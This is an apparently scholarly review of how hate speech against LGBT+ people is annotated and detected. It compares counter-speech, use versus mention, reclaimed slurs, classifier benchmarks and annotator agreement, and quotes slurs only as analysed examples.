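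Narrower labels would help. Two annotators may never agree on whether "keep trans women out of women's sport" is transphobic, but they should easily agree that it calls for exclusion from sport. If a dataset recorded whether a comment alleges illness, denies someone's gender identity or calls for exclusion, each platform could apply its own rule without relabeling the comments. Platforms would still need some facts that aren't in the text, such as whether the target is a public figure.

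Annotators can't settle whether an opinion ought to count as abuse by voting, because even a unanimous vote would show only that they share a view. Stricter instructions can make annotators give the same answer, but then whoever wrote the instructions has made the decision.

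## How is counter-speech told apart from the abuse it answers?

Anyone who disputes a claim usually has to say what the claim is. Take two invented posts:

- "Gay people are a disease."
- "My uncle wrote that gay people are a disease, so I've blocked him."

The second post quotes the first in full, and only the words "wrote that" and "blocked" mark it as a rebuttal. Many replies are also angry, and a program may treat their insults as a sign of abuse.

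### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. The first writer uses the words to insult gay people, while the second mentions them to report what the uncle said. Gligorić and colleagues found two kinds of mention relevant to counter-speech. A writer may attribute words to someone else, as the second writer does, or comment on the words themselves, as in "Stop calling gay people deviants". Quotation marks would make the difference clearer, but people often leave them out online.

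The distinction between using and mentioning abusive language doesn't settle every case. "You should be ashamed of yourself" can be counter-speech without mentioning any abusive language. Someone who writes "I'd never call him a pervert, but plenty of people do" only mentions the insult but still conveys it. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people can hide their intentions this way, so a rule that exempts mentions would let some abuse through.

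They tested language models on hateful statements and on replies that experts had written to them. The models had to decide whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it and, as a separate task, whether it was hate speech. GPT-4, which made the fewest errors overall, misclassified 20% of the replies as using hateful language and called 8.9% of them hate speech. Perspective's score for attacks on identity wrongly flagged 21% of the replies.

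GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly flag a reply when it had also mistaken a mention for a use: it did so 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it had recognised the mention. These two figures also include replies to misinformation. Quotation marks seemed to make wrong flags more likely, since GPT-4 flagged 29% of the replies that contained them and 7% of the others. But the percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks, of which it flagged two.

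Errors also varied by target. GPT-4 flagged 2.2% of the replies about LGBT+ people and 12.2% of those about Jews. Ordinary users' replies are probably harder to classify than these expert-written ones, because experts tend to write more politely.

Better instructions removed most of the errors. Gligorić and colleagues explained to GPT-4 the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it, told it that a mention doesn't make a text hateful, gave it examples and asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4 then flagged only 1.55% of the counter-speech replies as hateful, and the share of real hate speech it detected fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%.

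In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) worked with social scientists to draw up a list of adjectives that describe a post's tone and intention. A language model estimates how well each adjective fits, and a small classifier uses those estimates to label the post. In principle, this can separate two posts that share most of their words. The system's macro F1 averaged 0.69 over five datasets, but that average doesn't show how often it confused counter-speech with hate.

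### Denunciations in HateCheck

A classifier's overall score can hide how well it handles specific kinds of text, such as denunciations of hate. *HateCheck* (2020) describes a test set that measures this. The set has 3,728 short English texts in 29 tests, each for a particular ability, such as recognising a threat. The researchers made many of the texts by filling in templates with the names of seven groups, including gay people and trans people. Two tests cover counter-speech, with 173 denunciations that quote hate and 141 that refer to it directly.

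The classifiers of the time did very badly on these two tests. Two versions of the early language model BERT, along with Perspective, got between 15.6% and 32.9% of the denunciations right. Random guessing would have got about half right, so these programs must have been treating the hateful words as strong evidence of hate, whatever the writer said about them. The published results for each group cover all the texts made from the templates, not just the denunciations, so they don't show whether denunciations of transphobia were harder to classify than denunciations of racism.

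Some newer models have made the same mistake. Melis and colleagues found that a small version of the language model Llama-3 misclassified 93.75% of cases such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

The latest large models do much better. Paschalides and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.974 for GPT-5.6 Luna on the whole of HateCheck. They give no separate score for denunciations, but Sol's overall score means it wrongly flagged at most about 80 of the 1,165 harmless texts. Even if all of those were denunciations, Sol got about three quarters of the 314 denunciations right, and the real figure is probably higher.

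This doesn't show that the problem has gone away in practice. HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have been trained on it. Paschalides and colleagues also told both models to judge counter-speech by its meaning, not by any hateful wording in it, and didn't test them without that instruction. HateCheck's denunciations are also tidy sentences with an obvious purpose, unlike many real replies.

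*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has counter-speech tests in ten languages, including Spanish, Italian and Portuguese but not Tamil.

### What a reply can attack

Levi, Ron and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues of Dissent*, studied 92 conversations from X, containing 720 posts. They labelled 123 posts as hate and 175 as counter-hate, their term for posts that oppose or denounce hate speech. The conversations concern hatred of Jews, but the scheme doesn't depend on the target. It divides counter-hate into three types by what the reply addresses. The examples here are invented replies to "Gay couples shouldn't be allowed near children."

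| What the reply addresses | Invented example | Posts of this type, out of 175 |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | "You're a bigot and everyone here knows it." | 125 |
| The target | "My two dads never missed a school play." | 30 |
| The content | "Show me one study that says children shouldn't be near gay couples." | 137 |

The counts add up to more than 175 because a post can have several types. A classifier is most likely to mistake the two common types for abuse, because replies to the speaker often contain insults and replies to the content often repeat the claim. The example about the two dads does neither, and it would look like hope speech without the post it answers.

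Hostile replies count as counter-hate in this scheme. In one published exchange, a user replies by calling the other "a weirdo who has been reported for racism". Attacks on the credibility of an opponent or a source appear in 69 of the 175 posts.

One trained annotator labelled the whole sample, so there are no agreement scores, and nobody can yet tell whether other people would apply the three types the same way. Levi and colleagues have since trained a team to label a larger dataset. They also chose conversations that contained both hate and counter-hate, so their counts don't show how often people answer abuse.

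Other schemes classify counter-speech by its method. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* lists several, and one of the simplest has five types: giving facts, denouncing, asking questions, pointing out hypocrisy and using humour. The survey defines counter-speech as non-aggressive, but some of the schemes it describes include "negative tone" or "shaming and labeling" as types, and it isn't clear how anyone could shame a person without some aggression.

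Finer types of counter-speech are also hard to detect automatically. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) describes a German project that labelled many strategies but had to merge most of them because there were too few examples for a classifier to learn from.

Angry replies are also a problem because classifiers often confuse profanity with hate. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports tests of open-source classifiers and Perspective on tweets in several languages. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group. A reply that swears at a homophobe fits that description, even if it quotes nothing.

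### Five borderline cases

Dencker and colleagues' own dataset has 7,388 pairs of a comment and a reply, in English and Danish, mostly about politics. Annotators judged separately whether each reply is hateful, whether it is constructive, and whether it agrees with the comment. A reply counts as constructive if it disapproves of hostility, offers reasoned criticism, or defends or comforts victims. A reply can be both hateful and constructive.

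The table applies the written rules of three schemes to invented posts, assuming that Levi and colleagues' scheme covers hatred of LGBT+ people. The first, third and fifth posts answer the claim that gay marriage will destroy society.

| Post | Chakravarthi and colleagues | Levi and colleagues | Dencker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive reply: "You're a bigot and a moron." | None of the above | Counter-hate (speaker) | Hateful, not constructive |
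| Report of abuse: "A man on the bus called me a pervert and spat at me." | Probably none of the above | Probably neither hate nor counter-hate | Not hateful, perhaps constructive |
| Sarcasm: "Yes, two brides and a cake will finish us all off." | Counter-speech, unless it needs facts | Counter-hate (content) | Not hateful, disagrees |
| Support that answers nobody: "Happy Pride, you are loved." | Hope speech | Neither hate nor counter-hate | Not hateful, perhaps constructive |
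| Defence that insults others: "Gay people are fine. Muslims are the disease." | None of the above | Counter-hate (target) | Hateful, perhaps constructive |

Aggressive replies get three quite different labels. Dencker and colleagues normally count demeaning insults as hateful, whatever provoked them. They make an exception for replies that only accuse someone of being hateful, so "You're homophobic" is not hateful. It isn't constructive either, because it gives no reason, and only the label "disagree" marks it as a rebuttal. Chakravarthi and colleagues give almost the same sentence, "That's terribly homophobic", as a model example of counter-speech.

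In *Pinpointing Fine-Grained Relationships between Hateful Tweets and Replies* (2022), Albanyan and Blanco label a reply as hate or counter-hate, then separately record whether it gives a justification and whether it attacks the author of the original tweet. "You're a bigot and a moron" would be counter-hate that attacks the author and gives no justification. Platforms could use these labels whether or not they tolerate angry replies.

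People who report abuse have to repeat it, so a filter that doesn't distinguish quoting abuse from committing it will remove victims' descriptions of it. Not all general hate speech datasets give annotators a rule for this. Of the four that Paschalides and colleagues compared, one explicitly excludes hate that the writer only reports or rejects. Another, HateCheck, treats counter-speech as harmless, a third relies on context, and the fourth's documentation doesn't address the question.

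Sarcasm reverses the literal meaning, so Dencker and colleagues had annotators judge agreement by what the writer meant. Ironic agreement therefore counts as disagreement. This is sensible, but annotators may still miss the irony, because some people sincerely believe claims that others make sarcastically, such as that gay marriage will destroy us all.

The last post in the table is the hardest to classify with a single label because it defends LGBT+ people and attacks Muslims. Chakravarthi and colleagues' scheme puts it in the same category as questions about where the beach is, because the abuse isn't aimed at LGBT+ people. In Levi and colleagues' sample, each post is hate, counter-hate or neither, so the label can't show both the defense and the attack. Albanyan and Blanco do record added hate, but only in replies that agree with the original tweet, according to Dencker and colleagues.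 Separate questions about hate and constructiveness work better here, but they still don't record that the hate is aimed at Muslims.

Separate questions don't make the judgments easy, however. Krippendorff's alpha for Dencker and colleagues' annotators was:

| Question | English tweets | Danish tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply hateful? | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Is it constructive? | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Does it agree with the comment? | 0.50 | 0.55 |

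All six figures are well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. In Danish, annotators agreed much less about constructive replies than about hateful ones. Rarity probably doesn't explain the gap, since constructive replies were slightly more common (13.5% against 10.5%).

### The same reply, alone and in context

The reply "That's disgusting. People like you shouldn't be allowed near children" is homophobic derogation if it appears under a photo of two men with a baby, but it condemns abuse, if aggressively, when it answers a comment saying that gay teenagers deserve a beating. Someone who saw the reply alone would probably guess that it was homophobic, because people often make this accusation against gay men.

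Levi and colleagues instructed their annotator to follow each branch of a conversation from the first post to the last. The annotator had to decide whether a post was hate based on the post itself, but could use the earlier posts to decide whether it was counter-hate.

To measure how much context helps a classifier, Dencker and colleagues trained two versions of each of four language models, one on the replies alone and one on the replies together with the comments they answered. Adding the comments raised the best model's average F1 over the three questions only from 0.816 to 0.820. Two other models gained 0.003 each, and the fourth lost 0.020.

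Context also had uneven effects on particular labels. It raised F1 for hateful replies from 0.65 to 0.67 in the best model but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.37 in another. Perhaps the second model sometimes labelled a reply hateful because of abuse in the comment above it.

Context still matters, although the best model scored 0.71 on whether a reply agreed with the original comment when it saw only the reply. It must have relied on clues in the reply, such as an opening "no" or an insult. Such clues are often enough, but a reply like "That's disgusting" could express agreement or disagreement, and an average over thousands of replies can obscure such cases.

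The choice of data may also have reduced the benefit of context. About 1,440 of the replies are constructive, and as many as 1,000 could come from a collection of replies that other researchers had already selected as positive responses to hate. If those replies have a recognisable style, a program can identify them without the text they answer. Dencker and colleagues cite three earlier projects in which context did improve the detection of counter-speech.

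Their experiment also tested only programs. The annotators could see the original comment when they labelled a reply, so the results don't show how many labels would change if people saw the reply alone. To measure that, researchers could give the same replies to two groups of annotators and show the original comments to only one group.

Annotators could see the neighbouring comments when they labelled comments such as "We should respect others feeling" as counter-speech. A classifier that receives only those five words has to guess what they answer, and a wrong guess counts as an error even if a person with the same information would have made it too.

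## When is a slur reclaimed rather than derogatory?

Annotators can often tell whether a reply is counter-speech by reading the comment above it, but to judge a slur they may also need to know who is writing. If a lesbian captions a photo of her friends "Brunch with my favourite dykes", few readers would call it abuse, but the same caption from a hostile neighbour would be an insult. Many posts don't indicate which kind of author wrote them.

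### Pride and insular reclamation

In reclamation, members of the group that a slur targets begin to use it without contempt. Lo Guercio and Carranza (2025), in *A metapragmatic stereotype-based account of reclamation*, add that members use it to express a positive attitude.

The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two common forms of reclamation, and *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) compares her account with a rival theory. In pride reclamation, people use the word publicly and with pride, and present it to everyone as a suitable name for the group. "Queer" is the standard example. In insular reclamation, people use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and they don't invite outsiders to use it. Jeshion's example is the n-word among Black people.

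How much an annotator needs to know about the author depends on how the word was reclaimed. An outsider can write "the queer community" without giving offence because "queer" has been reclaimed through pride. But an outsider who uses an insularly reclaimed word, one reclaimed only for use within the group, may offend even with friendly intentions.

A list of reclaimed words wouldn't be enough to determine the label, however, because reclamation is slow and often incomplete. In Jeshion's account, a few people first use the word in a new way, others imitate them, and the new meaning may exist alongside the old one for a long time. "Queer" was a common and harmful slur when activists began to reclaim it in the 1980s. Some handed out flyers headed "Queers Read This" at New York's Pride parade in 1990. Other people kept using the word as an insult throughout this period.

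Claudia Bianchi's rival theory explains individual uses of a slur without assuming that its meaning has changed. In her example, a gay man tells a gay friend that he is sure their new colleague is a "faggot". He is saying that the colleague is gay, but he echoes the bigot's word to mock the idea that gay people deserve contempt. The fact that he is gay himself is strong evidence that he rejects that idea. A heterosexual speaker may reject it just as firmly, but a stranger who overheard him couldn't be sure, and annotators are usually in the same position as the stranger.

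### Twelve ways to use a slur

Many uses of slurs are neither hateful nor reclaimed. In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) developed a scheme of four categories, divided into twelve uses, and applied it to 39,811 Reddit comments that each contained one of three slurs, for gay men, Black people or trans people.

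| Category | Uses | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Applying the slur to someone; using it against the community in general; writing it on its own; sexualising people; self-deprecation | 20,531 |
| Appropriative | Reclamation | 553 |
| Non-derogatory, non-appropriative | Counter-speech; direct quotation; discussion of the word; recollection of hearing it; sarcasm | 16,729 |
| Homonym | An unrelated word with the same spelling | 1,998 |

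The third category, for slurs that are quoted or discussed, is the important addition. In this scheme, such slurs keep their derogatory force, while reclaimed slurs lose it. Someone who writes that classmates call him a slur every day isn't insulting anybody, but he hasn't reclaimed the word either, so his comment wouldn't fit well in a scheme with only "hateful" and "reclaimed" categories.

Self-deprecation counts as derogatory, so the Mexican tweet in which a man calls himself a "fag" when talking about pain would probably go in that category even if he is gay. That matches the label Vásquez and colleagues gave it.

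Only 1.4% of the comments are reclaimed uses, although Kurrek and colleagues deliberately included communities that support the people the slurs target. The true share may be higher, because the definition requires the writer to belong to the targeted group, which a single comment often doesn't show. Annotators also generally labelled a comment with several slurs by its most derogatory use, so a comment that described an insult and then reclaimed the word could be labelled derogatory.

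Twenty annotators worked in pairs, which the researchers chose so that the two members differed as much as possible in sexuality, ethnicity and gender. When a pair disagreed on a comment, the researchers, who had designed the categories, made the final decision, as the designers of the seven-category scheme also did.

### The same sentence from two authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested directly how much the author's identity matters. They started with tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and chose those that used slurs in a way that might not be derogatory, but that Detoxify, the program behind Dacon and colleagues' labels, scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled each blank in turn with eight slurs, including "queer",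 "sissy" and "dyke", to create the dataset QueerReclaimLex.

Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the sentences, with two assigned to each. They decided whether each sentence would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to (the in-group), and again if the author didn't (the out-group). They labeled 15.5% of the sentences harmful with an in-group author and 82.4% with an out-group author, so the label for roughly two thirds of the sentences depended on whether the author was assumed to belong to the group.

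Some of this gap comes from the instructions. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including stereotyping a minority and using a slur pejoratively, applied only to out-group authors. An in-group author's sentence counted as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The original tweets also came from likely in-group members, so many would sound odd or rude from anyone else. The experiment shows that these annotators took the author's identity into account, but the gap may not be the same size for ordinary posts.

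Two of the annotators also recorded how each sentence used the slur. They adapted the twelve uses of Kurrek and colleagues and could choose several for one sentence:

- **Naming people:** self label, other label and group label.
- **Talking about words or identity:** quote, recollection, discussion of the slur and discussion of identity.
- **Other uses:** reclamation, counter-speech, sarcasm, sexualization and neologism (a new word or form made from the slur).

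In-group authors were most likely to cause harm when they applied the slur to someone else or to a group, or used it sarcastically. They caused no harm when recalling the slur. Out-group authors were less likely to cause harm when they quoted, recalled or discussed the slur, discussed identity or answered abuse. But annotators were often unsure about these uses, and chose "uncertain" 221 times for out-group authors, compared with 82 times for in-group authors.

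Jeshion's theory suggests that outsiders should be freer to use "queer" than the other slurs. The results offer little support for this, since the choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' scores. Perhaps a joke such as "none of you queers talk to me" sounds insulting from an outsider even when the word itself is acceptable.

The annotators gave the same answer for 83% of sentences with an in-group author and 69.5% with an out-group author. Dorn and colleagues also report kappas of 0.80 and 0.60, but these can't be compared with figures from other datasets. A kappa of 0.80 with 83% raw agreement implies that chance agreement was only 15%, yet two people who use three options (here harmful, not harmful and uncertain) in similar proportions agree by chance at least a third of the time. The researchers may have used a weighted kappa that treats "uncertain" as partial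 agreement, but they don't say so. They also removed 88 sentences that one annotator called harmful and the other harmless, so the dataset excludes the strongest disagreements.

The language models they tested are now old. GPT-3.5 did very badly on 464 sentences whose wording clearly showed that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, such as one with the phrase "some of us". The published scores imply that only about 15 of these sentences were harmful but that GPT-3.5 flagged more than half.

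### Reclaimed slurs in Italian, Spanish and English

The MultiPRIDE competition is a larger and more recent test. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) describe 4,983 posts written between 2020 and 2022 and labelled by 165 native speakers. Five people read each post and answered yes or no to whether its LGBT+ terms were "used in a reclaimed way", and the majority answer became the gold label. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they were LGBT+.

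| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Annotators | 30 | 65 | 70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1 from the text alone | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| F1 for reclaimed posts in that run | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Agreement in English was only a little better than chance. If annotators answered "yes" as often as "yes" appears in the gold labels, then when one annotator considered a slur reclaimed, a second agreed about 23% of the time in English, 41% in Spanish and 68% in Italian. The real figures are probably somewhat higher, because a majority vote discards "yes" answers from only one or two people, but the order of the languages is unlikely to change.

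This doesn't show that Italians understand reclamation better, because the three sets of posts differ in several ways. The Italian set has the most reclaimed examples. Italian annotators also labelled about 300 posts each on average, compared with 110 to 120 for the others, so they had more practice. The Italian and Spanish posts, but not the English ones, came with the author's profile biography, which the organisers mention as helpful to annotators.

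The words in the posts probably matter even more. The organisers searched for neutral terms such as "trans" and "gay" as well as slurs. "Trans" appears in more than three quarters of the Italian test posts that aren't reclaimed, and in almost none of those that are. Few annotators would struggle to tell that an ordinary use of "trans" isn't a reclaimed slur. *Forcio*, *forci* and *forcia*, respellings of *frocio* (a slur for gay men) with two letters swapped, appear only in reclaimed posts. They may account for up to 61 of the 139 reclaimed posts in the Italian test set.

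More than two thirds of the English test posts contain "faggot" or its plural, which was reclaimed in 48 posts and not reclaimed in 422. Annotators had to judge these posts from context, without a telltale spelling or a biography. The English figure is therefore probably a better guide to how well people agree when the word alone doesn't show whether it is reclaimed.

Still, easy words don't fully explain the Italian result. *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026) reports that annotators in an earlier Italian study had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.57 when looking for reclaimed slurs in tweets from the HODI competition.

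### What annotators counted as reclaimed

Two of the published examples suggest that people interpreted the question differently. In one, an English writer says he uses the word "tranny" all the time, but only about his cars, because trans people are "too fabulous" to have their names abbreviated. The gold label is "reclaimed". The writer is friendly to trans people, but he hasn't used the slur for anyone. Under Kurrek and colleagues' scheme, this would be a homonym, since the word is short for a car's transmission, or perhaps a discussion of the slur.

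An Italian post asks opponents of LGBT+ rights whether they are afraid they will no longer be able to beat and insult *froci*. Annotators also labelled this post "reclaimed", although the writer is repeating the opponents' word to criticise them, which Kurrek and colleagues would probably call counter-speech. The annotators may have used "reclaimed" to mean "not hateful".

The label "not reclaimed" is just as broad. It covers an attack on "rainbow" *finocchi* (another slur for gay men), a statement that trans people are human beings, and a complaint by a Spanish speaker who says people in a Pride procession shouted that he was a *marica* too. The marchers may well have meant the word as a friendly invitation, but the writer found it disrespectful. So a platform couldn't treat every post labelled "not reclaimed" as abuse.

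The posts also represent some kinds of reclamation better than others. To find enough examples, the organisers kept posts with words such as "pride", "rainbow" and "rights". This favours public statements of identity, which are close to Jeshion's pride reclamation. Insular uses, such as affectionate insults between friends, are probably underrepresented because they don't usually include these words.

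### What the classifiers learned

Nineteen teams entered the competition. Their scores overstate how well the programs found reclaimed posts, because macro F1 also counts the easier task of recognising posts that aren't reclaimed. In English, a program that never found a reclaimed post would still score about 0.48. The winning system scored 0.64. It labelled 67 test posts as reclaimed, was right about 22 of them, and missed another 37 reclaimed posts.

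In Italian, Crescenzi and colleagues came second with a simple program that counts words and short strings of letters and gives each a weight, without analyzing grammar or who is speaking. Its macro F1 was 0.896, compared with the winner's 0.898. Spelling and vocabulary therefore provide much of the information needed to label the Italian posts. Length may help too, since reclaimed posts in the training data averaged 127 characters and the others 216.

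Crescenzi and colleagues then examined 20 of the program's errors. Five were angry or ironic posts with reclaimed slurs, and another five quoted homophobic slurs to criticise or mock them. Four made sense only as part of a conversation. In three others, people described themselves, as in *frocia lo sono pure io* ("I'm one too", with the slur in the feminine). A human reader would probably find these three the easiest, but they contain no words of pride for the program to detect.

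Teams using large language models won only the English task. The winning team gave Claude 4.5 Haiku a list of reclaimed slurs and let it make the final decision. The same approach found 91% of the reclaimed Spanish posts, but 59% of the posts it labelled as reclaimed were not. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so these results don't show what the largest models can do.

Before training, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, used a program to find and remove posts whose gold labels looked wrong. This makes sense if an annotator mislabeled a post by accident, but when agreement is low (alpha = 0.16), an unexpected label may well come from a three-to-two vote rather than a mistake. The team's F1 for reclaimed posts was 0.81 in Italian and 0.31 in English, slightly below the winners in both.

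### Does it help to know about the author?

Most programs in the MultiPRIDE evaluation did worse when they could read the author's biography. The organisers had expected biographies to help, because they can reveal the author's identity, and ran a second task in Italian and Spanish to test this. Of the 24 systems they could compare with and without biographies, 15 scored lower with them, by up to 0.15. The other nine gained about 0.03 at most. The best Italian score barely changed, at 0.902, and the best Spanish score fell from 0.78 to 0.74.

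Some biographies help readers interpret a post. One Spanish author's biography, in translation, reads "They call me a feminist, a red and a dyke", which makes it easy to interpret a cheerful post that greets "dykes", among others. But another reads only "I live for that energy!", and teams complained of entries such as "Music lover" and "Madrid". Most systems joined the biography to the post, so irrelevant words could outweigh the useful ones.

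One team trained a program to estimate whether each author was LGBT+. The team still scored below the organisers' basic system in both languages. Even if this approach worked better, a platform would have to guess its users' sexual orientation or gender identity to moderate their posts, and many users would reasonably object.

Where someone posts may be more helpful than their biography. In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022) found that information about the online community made classifiers more accurate and reduced false alarms. A slur in a support group for trans people is more likely to be reclaimed than the same slur in a forum that exists to mock them. Using community information also avoids guessing anything about an individual, but it works only on sites divided into communities.

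### Do newer models understand queer slang?

A model can't recognise a reclaimed word if it doesn't know what the word means. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) tested this knowledge with 1,024 English sentences from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. They had listed 118 terms used by LGBT+ people, and 77 of them appeared in the sentences. Some are reclaimed slurs, such as "queer" and "butch", but many are ordinary slang, such as "slay".

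Researchers asked four language models to define queer slang terms and checked 50 definitions by hand for each of two models under two conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of its definitions right when it saw only the term, and 100% when it also saw an example sentence and was told to answer as an expert on queer slang. Llama 4 Scout went from 64% to 90%, and its remaining definitions were partly correct. Without context, the models often chose the everyday meaning of a word such as "bear", which is also slang for a large, hairy gay man.

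These results suggest that not knowing the vocabulary is no longer the models' main obstacle, at least in English. They don't show that the models can tell a friendly use from a hostile one, because Denitto and Savoldi removed hostile and ambiguous sentences from the dataset. Some of the definitions also didn't mention that a word was reclaimed or that it could be harmful if an outsider used it, which may be what a moderator most needs to know.

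### Hostility within the group

Even knowing for certain that the author belongs to the group wouldn't be enough to label a slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Kotajärvi (2024), in *In-group Hate Speech*, studied 10,593 comments from 2015–2016 and 2023–2024 on /lgbt/, a section of the anonymous forum 4chan whose users seem to be mostly transgender.

The best-known slur for trans people appeared 254 times. Some users applied it admiringly to other trans women, and when the word was hostile on its own, users were insulting themselves. Most of the contempt for others came through newer terms, such as "hon", a mocking word for a trans woman whom others easily recognise as trans. Another term, "AGP", comes from a theory that some trans women are men aroused by the idea of being women, and users applied it to trans women they wanted to distinguish from themselves. Between the two periods, terms specific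 to the forum rose from about 17% to about 40% of the forum's words for trans people.

Because the forum is anonymous, Kotajärvi couldn't confirm who wrote any comment, and some of the hostility may have come from outsiders. But the finding is consistent with QueerReclaimLex, where in-group authors were judged most likely to cause harm when they applied a slur to other people. A moderation rule that excused every in-group author would allow this abuse. A filter for only the older slur would also miss much of it, and would flag people complimenting each other.

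## Do LGBT+ annotators label differently, and do they agree with each other?

Several research teams have chosen annotators on the basis that it may matter who labels a slur, as well as who wrote it. Three LGBT+ Italians labelled the tweets for HODI, members of a university LGBT society labelled the English comments for the seven-category scheme, and the organisers of MultiPRIDE tried to balance LGBT+ annotators with others. These choices make sense if LGBT+ people notice things in a post that others miss. But a dataset usually has only a few LGBT+ annotators, so researchers who treat their labels as the community's view also assume that a different few would have chosen much the same labels.

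### Three groups rate the same comments

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal et al., 2022) compared three groups of American annotators: LGBT+ people, African Americans, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned LGBT+ people, a third African Americans, and a third neither. The annotators rated each comment for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect bad enough to make people leave a discussion. They also looked for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity.

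The LGBT+ group gave slightly harsher ratings than the control group. Its odds of giving a harsher rating were 4% higher for toxicity, 10% higher for attacks on identity and 22% higher for threats. For example, if the control group saw an attack on identity in 10% of comments, the LGBT+ group would see one in about 11%. The differences were statistically significant, but with 382,500 sets of ratings, even very small differences can be significant.

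The two groups differed much more on some individual comments. On 12.5% of comments, the groups' average toxicity ratings were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. One commenter called homosexuality and "transgender sex" deviations from normal human behaviour. All five LGBT+ annotators found this toxic, and no control annotator did. Another wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control annotators found that toxic, and no LGBT+ annotator did. Perhaps the control annotators reacted to "fear" and "gay" appearing in the same sentence.

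These examples aren't typical, because Goyal and colleagues chose them from the 100 comments with the widest gaps. Chance also accounts for some of the 12.5%, since two groups of five drawn from the same population would sometimes differ by a full point. The LGBT+ group gave the milder rating about as often as the harsher one, which is what chance alone would produce.

The researchers also point out that 71% of the comments with a wide gap mention an identity, compared with 49% of those with no gap. They recommend asking members of the relevant group to check such comments. But the sample was designed so that about two thirds of its comments mention LGBT+ people or African Americans, so 71% is only a little higher than expected.

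Finally, they trained the same language model separately on each group's labels and compared the three versions by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. On HateCheck, the version trained on LGBT+ annotators' labels did best (0.79, against 0.75 for the control group's version and 0.71 for the African American group's). The order was reversed on a test set of ordinary news comments, where the LGBT+ group's version scored 0.87, the control group's 0.90 and the African American group's 0.91.

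### Outsiders can also be harsher

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found a difference in the opposite direction. When LGBT+ annotators and outsiders disagreed about a post on LGBT+ people, more often the outsiders saw harm and the LGBT+ annotators didn't. The dataset has about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 short posts about eight groups, and 945 of the posts are about LGBT+ people. Three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders rated each post. Across all eight groups, insiders and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic for 27.5% of posts.

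The wording of the question may explain why this result differs from that of Goyal and colleagues. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. An LGBT+ annotator can answer from experience, but an outsider has to guess how other people would feel and may err on the side of caution. The material was also artificial, since one language model wrote the posts and another added an earlier comment and a reply to many of them.

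Both studies treat LGBT+ people as a single group. A gay man therefore counts as an insider when he rates a post about trans women, even though he may know no more about transphobia than a straight annotator.

Telling a language model to answer as an LGBT+ person may not be an adequate substitute for recruiting LGBT+ annotators. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of role-play for many demographic groups, using about 136,000 hate speech labels from more than 8,000 people. The models' answers varied with the identity they were told to adopt, but the differences didn't match those between the real groups. The models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do better.

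### Identity or beliefs?

People who share an identity often share beliefs too, and the beliefs may have more influence on their labels. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured both in research on racism. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questionnaires about their views. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people. Some of the results for those five are:

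| Annotators' characteristic | Association with rating the posts as offensive |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be unrestricted | r = −0.39 |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 |
| Being Black and not white | d = 0.30 |

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. The first row means that people with stronger racist beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive. The last row uses a different measure, d, which is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.30 corresponds to an r of only about 0.10 to 0.15. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

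In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to give the anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the effect was weaker. Sap and colleagues left homophobia to future research. Annotators' beliefs about homosexuality and gender identity probably matter in the same way, but these studies can't show how much.

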